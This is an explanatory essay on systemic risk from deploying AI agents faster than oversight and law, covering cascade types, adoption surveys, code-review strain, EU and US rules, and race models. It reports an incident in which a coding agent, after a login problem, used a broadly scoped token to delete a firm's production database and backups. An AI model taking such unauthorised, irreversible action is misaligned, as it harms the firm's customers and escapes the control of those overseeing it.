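# Systemic risk from deploying AI agents and generative systems faster than regulation and understanding can follow

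## What the claim says and what systemic risk means

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure impairs a whole system, such as finance or communications, not only the part where it began. Economists developed the idea for banks. Lawyers, computer scientists and writers on insurance now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). They claim that when many organisations race to deploy similar AI systems under weak oversight, a failure can spread from one user or firm to the whole system. Nobody has yet shown that AI agents caused a system-wide collapse, so the claim is about a possibility, and most of the evidence for it is indirect.

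In a small example of what is at issue, an AI coding agent deleted the working database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, on 24 April 2026. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent (Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) took nine seconds and used a single command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find records for people arriving to pick up their cars. Landymore's *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* reports that the agent met a login problem during a routine task, found an access token with blanket authority, and used it to delete a storage volume. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor. PocketOS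 worked from a three-month-old backup until Railway restored the data. Much of this comes from the founder, Jer Crane, who relied on the agent's own explanation of its actions, and Landymore rightly warns that such an account is not wholly reliable.

That failure affected one company and its customers over a weekend. Suppose that a thousand firms run the same agent with similar permissions. If their failures are independent, and each firm has a one per cent chance of losing its database in a given year, then about ten firms a year will lose one, at scattered times, and thirty in a year would be extremely rare. Cloud engineers can cope with ten. But suppose instead that the one per cent is the chance of a flawed model update that makes every copy of the agent delete its database. The average is still ten firms a year, but in most years nothing happens. When the flawed update does come, a thousand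 databases vanish in a morning, the engineers who could restore them face a thousand requests at once, and stranded customers can't find an unaffected rental firm. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) expresses this mathematically, showing that when agents share a model, worst-case losses can't fall below a certain level, however many agents are added.

### Agents, models and oversight

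An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools to pursue a goal with limited human direction. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish "goal autonomy", which stays with the user, from "solution autonomy", which the agent has. The agent chooses the means, may change them as it works, and can bring in other agents or make payments. A generative system produces text, code, images or other content on request. Its output does little damage until a person or program acts on it, which can happen very quickly with code.

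Both usually run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, such as Claude Opus 4.6, on which developers build many products and agents. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI models" and has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission considers them covered by the existing rules for AI systems and models.

Deployment means putting an AI system to real use, inside a company or with customers. Oversight is the set of checks that let people at the firm or a public authority see, approve, stop or reverse what a system does. Reed and colleagues argue that oversight is only formal unless reviewers have visibility, expertise, authority and the practical capacity to act. At PocketOS, for example, Crane had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration, but nothing between the agent and the database required a human to confirm the deletion, and nobody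 at the company knew the token existed.

### Two definitions of systemic risk

The financial definition dates from the aftermath of the crisis that began in 2007. *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), written for the G20 governments by the IMF, the BIS and the secretariat of the FSB (a board of regulators), defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy. A sharp rise in the cost of a financial service counts as a disruption, even if the service is still available. A fall in share prices that makes households poorer does not count if it disrupts no financial service.

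Under the same guidance, how much the failure of one part would matter depends on its size, how easily others could supply the same service, and its links with the rest. Small institutions can matter as a group if they fall into distress together, which is the situation of the thousand firms. The state of the economy also matters, because in a weak economy the failure of a fairly unimportant firm can set off a general loss of confidence.

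The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk quite differently. Under point 65 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, it is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer of a model through the firms that adapt it to the people who use the products. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows that the amendments of July 2026 did not change this wording.

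The European definition covers harms that the financial one leaves out. Under the Act, a model could pose a systemic risk by slowly eroding fundamental rights or democratic processes, even if it interrupts no service. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) describes a shift from failures inside a network of institutions to a model's effects on society, and considers the resulting definition so open-ended that developers decide much of what it covers.

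But the Act's definition also leaves out risks that the financial one includes, because the financial one does not depend on how advanced the failing part was. If a thousand firms lost their databases through a cheap, outdated model or an ordinary script, a financial regulator would ask only what had stopped working and who depended on it. It is doubtful whether such a loss would qualify under Article 3(65), which requires the risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Carey also finds that the Act places systemic risk at the level of the model, while the harm arises in the systems that firms build from it, and those may escape close supervision unless they fall into one of the Act's high-risk categories.

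Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) try to cover both kinds of harm in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*. They define systemic risk as the risk of events that significantly impair a system of people and technology, or a large part of it, or that may seriously damage social values, assets or goods. The last clause is so broad that almost any widespread harm fits. Their examples are more useful because they show that the same fault can be systemic in one place and a nuisance in another. A computer virus can collapse a power grid almost at once, but a gas network with the same virus still has gas in its pipes. They also expect virus scanners and backups to keep a coordinated attack from bringing down the internet completely. For a claim about cascades, the financial sense of systemic risk, extended to services such as power, communications and health care, is easier to test because an observer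 can check whether the service stopped.

### The claim as four premises

The claim is easier to examine in pieces, since evidence for one piece is often no evidence for the others.

1. Organisations deploy agents and generative systems faster than anyone tests them or writes rules for them.
2. The deployed systems share components and have connections to one another.
3. Those who deploy do not bear the whole cost of a failure.
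4. Existing safeguards do not close the gap.

Haste is not the only obstacle to testing. Reed and colleagues point out that knowledge is scattered along the supply chain. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not its eventual uses, while the firm that uses it knows the use but may not know its weaknesses. Some faults arise only from the combination of model and use, so nobody can see them before deployment. Crane wrote that the industry builds agents into live systems faster than it builds the safety architecture for them. He had just lost his database, so he was writing as an injured party, and one case cannot show how often such losses happen.

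Many products run on a few models and a few clouds, but it is less clear whether they would fail together. Two firms with the same model may give it different instructions, data and permissions, so an error that is disastrous at one may be harmless at the other. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis of how insurers might cover agents, treats dependence on a handful of model providers as a single point of failure, but it also notes that security researchers found most documented vulnerabilities before anyone exploited them at scale.

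Economists call a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality. The IMF, BIS and FSB treat externalities as fundamental to systemic risk because each bank has reason to manage its own risk and return, but little reason to consider what its risk-taking does to the system. PocketOS suffered badly from its own choice of tool, so it had some incentive to be careful, but the rental firms and their customers also suffered and had no say in the choice. Reed and colleagues add that a firm that monitors its agents closely produces evidence that a regulator can use against it, so the firm may be better off not knowing what its agents do.

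Reed and colleagues argue that the safeguards protecting the financial system as a whole address human failure, not failures that emerge between interacting agents. They also argue that traditional outsourcing rules deal poorly with dependence on a few technology suppliers. Not all safeguards are legal, and Railway did recover the data, but the question for systemic risk is whether it could have done so for a thousand customers on the same day.

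If deployed systems turn out to have little in common and few links, hasty deployment would cause many local accidents but not a systemic failure. If safeguards hold under load, cascades start and then stop. The externality instead explains why firms would not slow down on their own, and hence why anyone might want public rules. A cascade could happen without it, even if every firm paid in full for the damage it did.

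### Four kinds of cascade

A cascade is a sequence in which one failure causes others, so that the total damage far exceeds the damage from the first failure. Writers on AI agents have proposed four kinds, all familiar from ordinary life.

A common fault is one defect that makes many systems fail together because they depend on the same component. When a substation trips, for example, every refrigerator in the district loses power. The flawed update that hits a thousand firms is another example. These failures don't cause one another, so they aren't a chain, but the damage can start one.

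Contagion occurs when an error or compromise passes from one connected system to the next. Among agents, it might spread through a message or a file containing a malicious instruction. In the models of *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, the connections between agents determine whether contagion spreads widely. Dividing the fleet into segments can contain it, but losses that come from agents sharing a model need a different remedy because segmentation does not reduce them.

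Herding means that many decision-makers act alike at once. For example, shoppers who hear of a toilet paper shortage buy up the stock and so cause the shortage. Reed and colleagues expect agents with similar models and training data to converge on similar strategies without agreeing to, faster and more strongly than people do. Depositors in a bank run also act alike without coordinating, so Reed and colleagues go too far in saying that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional, but their point about speed still holds.

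Overload is failure that spreads because the remaining machines or staff can't handle all the traffic, reviews or repairs. If a city closes one of its three bridges, the other two jam. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a fictional disaster in 2028 caused mostly by overload. A bug takes down a large internet provider. Its customers' agents rent replacement servers elsewhere, agents at the other cloud firms mistake the rush for an attack and throttle it, companies switch on their own machines, and the demand for electricity leads to blackouts. Every agent in the story does what its owner wanted. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence, but it shows that testing agents one at a time could miss the danger entirely.

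### Why early control is difficult

Such effects can be hard to prevent even when they are foreseeable in outline. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard explanation in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody can predict its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, people and firms have adapted to the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, fits agents rather well. A trial at one firm cannot show how a thousand firms using agents will affect each other, and once a thousand firms have rebuilt their work around an agent, withdrawing it would be disruptive. Collingridge recommended proceeding by small, reversible steps, keeping designs flexible and the consequences of errors small.

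The pacing problem, a narrower idea that Larry Downes put forward in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), is that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. It is distinct from Collingridge's problem, though some writers treat the two as the same. Passing laws faster would ease the pacing problem but leave Collingridge's largely intact, because legislators would still not know what to write. The AI Act suffered from both. Carey recounts that ChatGPT appeared almost two years after the Commission had proposed the law, and that legislators added the provisions on systemic risks late in the process, before anyone knew much about those risks.

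Existing law can sometimes cover new technology without new rules. Reed and colleagues describe a case in which the Dutch tax authority's automated scoring wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the data protection regulator rejected that defence under existing law. General duties of this kind can apply to almost any technology, but they are mostly enforced after the harm has occurred, so they offer little protection if the harm cascades.

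### What would count for and against the claim

A growing list of accidents does not by itself show systemic risk, because ten times as many agents would produce roughly ten times as many accidents even if every one stayed local. Clustered failures would support the claim, such as agents at unrelated firms failing within hours of each other from one cause, or an error spreading from one company's agents to another's, with a loss of service that outlasts the first fault. So would evidence that firms release systems sooner when outsiders bear more of the losses, or that a backup that works for one customer fails when many need it at once.

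Different evidence would count against each premise of the claim. Agents running on the same model might make different mistakes in different firms. When a large provider goes down, its customers might move to another within the hour. Staged releases, which give a change to a small group before everyone else, might catch most faults while they are still small. Seeing any of these repeatedly under realistic load should substantially lower one's estimate of the risk.

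The absence of a collapse so far is only weak evidence against systemic risk. In the example of the thousand firms, if a common fault has a one per cent chance of causing a collapse each year, there is about a 97 per cent chance of three years without one. If scattered accidents also happen, nearly every year looks the same whether or not the firms share the fault. Giving the same faulty input to many firms' agents under controlled conditions and counting how many fail together would be a better test than waiting.

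## How fast deployment, oversight and law have moved

Checking the first premise means comparing how fast organisations are deploying agents and generative systems with how fast testing, supervision and law are changing. Several surveys measure deployment. Evidence on oversight comes from a handful of studies, because oversight mostly happens inside companies that publish little about it. The dates of laws are known, but there is no obvious way to compare them with the percentage of firms deploying these systems.

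### How many organisations use agents

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the consultancy McKinsey's annual AI survey of organisations, which 1,719 people answered online in May and June. The survey counted a system as an AI agent only if it planned and carried out several steps of a workflow on its own. Of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, meaning it had moved past experiments and pilots. A year earlier the share was 27 per cent. At smaller organisations it stayed at about 22 per cent.

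These figures are shares of respondents, who may not know what other departments are doing. About 600 people answered for large organisations. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of around four percentage points, so a rise of thirteen points is probably more than noise. But an online survey by a firm that sells advice on AI may well attract people whose employers are keen on it. A company also counts if only one of its departments qualifies. The figures for individual functions are far lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* lists 12 per cent for IT, 11 for knowledge management, 10 for software engineering and 3 for manufacturing, across organisations of all sizes.

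Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American businesses whether they use AI. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share on the same question rose about four points, from 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026. At that pace, the number of firms using AI would grow by roughly a third in a year.

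Most American firms are small, which probably explains much of the gap between this figure and McKinsey's. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that the 18 per cent rises to 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. In a survey cited by Allen (2026) in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, an even higher share of people, about 41 per cent, used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them may use tools that their employers do not count or do not know about, and a firm can hardly oversee use that it does not know about. None of these American figures measures the use of agents specifically, so a shop that writes its adverts with a chatbot counts the same in the Census figure as a bank with a thousand agents.

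Allen reports that adoption grew 68 per cent in the year to September 2025, about twice the later pace, but this difference does not show that adoption has slowed, because the two rates measure different things. In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question from whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services" to whether it used AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026).

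Firms have become better at predicting their own adoption of AI. TechInformed describes a working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared firms' plans with what they reported six months later. In 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14 per cent. In late 2025 a little over 20 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were using it by then. The late 2025 survey therefore gave six months' notice of roughly how many firms would use AI, but not of what they would allow it to do.

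The usual figure for finance is that 52 per cent of firms are adopting agents. It comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), and the Financial Stability Board cited it in June 2026 when it recommended controls on agents. According to a Reuters report in TechCentral (2026), the 52 per cent consists of 23 per cent who were scaling agents or transforming their business with them and 29 per cent, more than half of the adopters, who were still running pilots. Retail Banker International describes all 52 per cent as "experimenting", which fits the firms running pilots better than "adopting" does.

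The Cambridge survey ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and covered 628 financial institutions, AI vendors and public authorities in 151 jurisdictions, according to Fintech News Switzerland. FinTech Global's *FinTechs dominate customer-facing AI use cases* puts the sample for the questions about uses of AI at 203 financial technology firms and 149 traditional institutions, or about two firms per jurisdiction. A payments start-up with twenty staff counts as much as a national bank. The 52 per cent figure does not measure the share of payments or loans that passes through agents, which a supervisor would want to know.

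### Code review at one company

The most detailed measurement of oversight under pressure comes from one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally read before someone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

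By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. AI does not account for all of the increase. A study by He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using AI tools, and used coworkers' output in the same months to filter out changes that affected everyone. Its main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5, with a small jump at first use and the rest building up over months of practice. Developers chose when to start, and other statistical methods gave smaller effects, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The volume matters more for oversight than the cause, because somebody had to review the pull requests whatever had produced them.

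In total the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent. The share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent.

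The percentages understate the change because the company had about 310 pull requests in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025. At the reported rates, the number that no person reviewed went from 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. People were still reviewing more than before, since the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, but the number of pull requests grew faster.

There were no obvious signs of breakage. The share of pull requests that engineers merged fell gradually from 91 to 85 per cent, but the share that reversed earlier changes did not rise, and authors did not follow their AI-written changes with a disproportionate number of bug fixes. Much of the earlier human review may have caught little, and the AI reviewers may have caught the rest. Alternatively, the defects may exist but not have surfaced yet. The data from He and colleagues cannot separate these explanations,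 because they include no records of outages or security holes and no way to judge how hard the new code will be to maintain.

They regard the productivity gain as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI, put no limit on spending and had many new code repositories. In its older repositories the gain was small and could have been due to chance. So fewer reviewers elsewhere may be in this position. But the company responded to the shortage by letting AI review AI-written code, which is cheap and easy for other firms to copy. If the AI reviewer and the AI author run on the same model, they may miss the same mistakes, and so may the pairs at other firms. Nobody has measured how often that happens at the company.

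### What developers disclose and what users allow

A firm that buys an agent depends on the developer's tests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) reviewed the public evidence of such tests for 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. It found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four had a safety document that covered the agent itself as well as the underlying model. Testing the model alone can miss a good deal, because what an agent does also depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

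The most autonomous agents were often poorly documented. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, works without asking for approval once a user has given it a task, and Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or third-party testing of it. For four agents, including IBM and HubSpot products, they found no documented way to stop a run. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. They also found that nearly all 30 agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which supports the second premise, that deployed systems share components.

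Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and ran no tests themselves, so their index would miss careful testing that a developer did not publish. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four of the 30. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* calls safety disclosure "dangerously lagging". That may be a fair description of disclosure, but it does not establish that testing lags too. The index also does not show whether, or how fast, disclosure has improved, because the 2024 edition used different criteria. Even if developers do test carefully, customers and regulators cannot rely on tests that have not been disclosed to them.

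Users decide how much of the remaining oversight to carry out. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and a sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users let it run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic's researchers conclude that as users gain experience, they shift from approving every step to watching for problems.

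That is plausible for code, which a developer can run and test before releasing it. It is less reassuring for actions that take effect at once, because few people watch closely enough to have stopped the agent at PocketOS in time. The trend may also partly reflect who stays, since people who reach 750 sessions presumably liked the results and may have been more trusting from the start.

In the longest one in a thousand turns, the time Claude Code worked unattended rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell back somewhat. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, so most use hardly changed.

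Among the customers' agents, a person seemed to be involved in 73 per cent of actions, and only 0.8 per cent of actions seemed irreversible. Human involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67 per cent) than on the simplest (87 per cent), which is worrying if complex tasks do more damage when they fail. Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic's checks showed that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures for involvement are probably lower. The 0.8 per cent amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample. Many may have been as harmless as an email to a customer, and some were probably tests, but Anthropic can see little of what its customers' systems do next.

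There is some evidence that heavy users of agents are also more careful. Tinkoff and colleagues identified 92 respondents who credited AI with significant value and at least 5 per cent of their organisation's earnings. In most business functions, this group was more than three times as likely as the rest to be scaling agents. It was also much more likely to report working against unauthorised or unintended actions. They selected the group for its success, though, so it is unlikely to include firms that deployed eagerly and had bad results.

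### The calendar of laws

The table sets out some of the main public measures as they stood in October 2026.

| Measure | Dates | Force and enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on developers of general-purpose models | Adopted June 2024; duties apply since 2 August 2025 | Binding; the European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Due on 2 August 2026; postponed to 2 December 2027 | Binding from the new date |
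| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Due on 2 August 2027; postponed to 2 August 2028 | Binding from the new date |
| New York's RAISE Act, on the most advanced models | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Binding state law, not yet in effect |
| Illinois audit duties | Apply from 2028 | Binding state law, not yet in effect |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed 29 September 2026 | Voluntary |
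| Questions from US bank supervisors about agents | Autumn 2026 | Existing supervisory powers; no specific new requirements |
| European Central Bank's request for recovery plans | Plans due by the end of October 2026 | Existing supervisory powers |

The European Union widened the gap between AI deployment and law by postponing its duties for high-risk systems. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have applied, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Firms gained sixteen months for the uses listed as high-risk and twelve for regulated products. The Commission had proposed a delay largely because the technical standards that firms need in order to comply were not ready. That is a sensible reason, but it also means that both understanding and law were behind deployment.

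The European duties on general-purpose models went ahead, but they applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them, so a developer that ignored them in that year risked no fine from the Commission. Those duties and the RAISE Act, which concerns frontier models, fall on the companies that build models. Neither is aimed at a small firm that leaves an access token with full permissions where its coding agent can find it. The European duties on high-risk uses do cover firms that use AI systems, but legislators postponed them.

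Six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company that breaks the accord faces embarrassment but no legal penalty. Embarrassment can hurt a company that sells to banks and governments, but whether it is enough to make companies comply will depend on whether anyone outside gets to see the auditors' findings.

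Bank supervisors could begin inquiries without new legislation. In October 2026 Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, relayed a Reuters report that the Federal Reserve and two other American regulators were questioning banks of all sizes about AI agents. They asked what limits the banks had set, who monitors and approves the agents' actions, whether anyone can trace a decision afterwards, and how a bank would stop an autonomous system. Reuters' sources said the regulators were still gathering information and had imposed no specific requirements.

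European supervisors focused on recovery. The European Central Bank gave banks until the end of October to submit plans for dealing with AI-assisted cyberattacks, including better backups. It also asked them to map where they and their suppliers use AI, so they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. One source said some institutions still had significant gaps. British supervisors encouraged the largest banks to look into standby systems that share no technology with their main ones, though these are expensive to build and maintain.

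These inquiries give a rough idea of how far supervisors were behind. When the Cambridge survey closed in January, 23 per cent of firms were already past the pilot stage. Nine months later, American regulators were asking banks how they would turn an agent off, though some may have asked informally before. Regulators also seem to have been worried for a while. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*, 59 per cent of regulators and 46 per cent of firms named cyber and operational resilience as a risk. Retail Banker International reports that 48 per cent of 130 authorities in the same survey were only exploring AI or not engaged with it. This is weaker evidence of a lag, because it concerns the authorities' own use of AI, and they can examine a bank's agents without using any themselves.

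Existing law also covers much of what agents do, as the Dutch benefits case showed, but is poorly suited to them. Reed and colleagues point out that a firm's legal responsibility for its agents or machines usually depends on what it could have foreseen and what precautions it took. If a firm could not have foreseen an AI agent's mistake, a court may find nobody at fault, however large the loss.

People often say that AI deployment is outpacing control without measuring both. Stanford HAI, a research institute, introduced its 2026 *AI Index* by saying that governance frameworks and evaluation methods "are struggling to match the pace" of the technology, and it treats this as the theme of every chapter. A cybersecurity partner at the accountancy firm Grant Thornton told Reuters that AI deployment often outpaces the ability to establish control. Both may be right, but of the studies described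 here, only the one by He and colleagues counts the work and the checks on it in the same place over the same months, and it covers one company. For the economy as a whole, there are data showing rising adoption and a list of legal dates, but no count of how many agents run without adequate checks.

### Whether adoption is slow where it matters

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the view that AI is being rushed into use. They distinguish inventing AI methods from turning them into products, and both from the spread of those products through the economy. They argue that although invention may be very fast, spread is limited by how quickly people and organisations can change their habits, and they expect it to take decades, as it did with electricity. They expect it to be slower still in work where mistakes are dangerous,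 because regulators demand evidence and firms fear the consequences of failure.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals. It had looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in use it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors far too many false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a reason why such tools spread slowly. But it also shows that tools can be deployed before their flaws are understood, since hospitals were already using this one when outside researchers discovered how poor it was.

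Much of the evidence fits their view. Most financial firms that had adopted agents were piloting them. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Although more companies were scaling AI than in 2025, the share of McKinsey's respondents who saw any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent. Tara Balakrishnan, who co-wrote the survey, says organisations tend to adopt technology more slowly than it advances because they can absorb only so much change. Reed and colleagues note that regulators tend to require testing and certification before anyone may use AI that controls a physical process, as in self-driving cars.

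The surveys are much less informative about high-risk work. McKinsey's industry breakdown includes only 52 respondents in healthcare and 44 in insurance, too few to tell slow adoption from moderately fast adoption. Among large organisations in general, agent use rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, which is hard to call slow even if many of them use agents in only one department.

More importantly, Narayanan and Kapoor compare adoption with invention, not with oversight, which is what the first premise is about. Adoption can lag far behind what the models can do and still outpace oversight. The company that He and colleagues studied took ten months to double its output per developer, which is slow compared with the release of new models, yet in that time it lost the ability to have a person look at every change.

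High-stakes organisations also depend on software that others write. A hospital or bank may take years to approve its own agent while installing updates from suppliers whose engineers adopted agents long ago. Its caution does little to protect it from the suppliers' agents. The car rental firms that relied on PocketOS were exposed in this way.

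## Economic models of releasing too early

A firm can test its product honestly, estimate the danger correctly and still release it too soon, because part of the damage from a failure would fall on others, an externality that the firm ignores. Competition also gives it a reason not to wait. Economic models of this problem derive results from stated assumptions and do not measure how often firms behave this way, so their relevance here depends largely on which assumptions fit AI agents.

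### One firm's decision

Suppose, for illustration, that a firm could sell its new agent today or spend a few more months testing it. Testing would cut the chance of a serious failure from 10 to 2 per cent. A failure would cost the firm $50 million and everyone else $450 million. Releasing now instead of later is worth $20 million to the firm and $25 million to society as a whole, including the firm.

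| Effect of testing first | For the firm | For society |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage avoided | 8% of 50 = 4 | 8% of 500 = 40 |
| Benefit of early release given up | 20 | 25 |
| Net result | Loses 16 | Gains 15 |

The firm releases at once, although society would be better off if it waited. A more accurate estimate of the risk would not change this, because even testing that removed the danger entirely would save the firm only 5.

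If the firm were liable for all the damage, testing would save it 40 and cost it 20, so it would wait. It would also wait under partial liability, as long as it expected a failure to cost it more than 250. But a start-up with assets of 200 can't lose more than 200, so testing would save it only 16, and it would release without waiting. Liability also deters early release only if victims can show who harmed them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and the harms from a failure that passes through several companies' agents are likely to be all three.

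Releasing first to 5 per cent of users reduces the expected net loss but does not by itself turn it into a gain. If damage grows in proportion to use, a failure in this group causes damage of 25 instead of 500. Early use by the group brings society a benefit of 1.25 and adds 2 in expected damage, for a net loss of 0.75, compared with 15 for a full release. The case for the small release therefore depends on what the firm learns from it. If those lessons lower the chance of failure in the later general release from 2 to 1.8 per cent, they reduce expected damage by 0.95, which more than offsets the loss of 0.75.

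However, damage may not grow in proportion to use. If damage spreads by contagion, 5 per cent of users could cause far more than 5 per cent of it. If damage can overload the capacity for repairs, a small release could make the technology look safer than it is, because plenty of that capacity would remain.

### Racing against rivals

The firm's gain of 20 from an early release probably depends on its competitors, because customers may sign with whichever firm releases first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme case in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and only one can win.

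Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a less capable team can still win by choosing less safety. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

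If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*), so teams choose that level of safety, or full safety if it exceeds 1. Extra rivals therefore reduce safety because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting safety.

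The formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge is harmful in this model because teams use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety if the runner-up is close behind. Ignorance is always safest, though public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low.

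Adding rivals can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

Some behavioural evidence supports the idea that weak competitors gamble. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that players also responded to their opponent's last move. Because the game's stakes were invented, the result shows how people react to a race but doesn't show how companies decide on releases.

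Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead studies two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, and it reaches the opposite conclusion about the effect of knowing a rival's progress. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. AI companies release products repeatedly and watch each other closely, so this second model seems closer to the market for agents.

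In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible when either firm's capability gets ahead of it. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. If the risk is high, restraint is stable even without a regulator. At intermediate levels both restraint and racing are stable, and at low levels only racing is. Ordinary failures of AI agents, such as losing a customer's database, barely threaten the developer, so self-interest gives it little reason to slow down.

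### Separating competition from the externality

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of a race comes from the externality and how much from the contest for a commercial prize. In his model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to put into research. Each lab takes into account only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, and arriving earlier improves its odds of winning the prize.

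| What the three labs face | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both the contest and the externality | 75% |
| Only the contest, with each lab counting all the hazard it adds | 33% |
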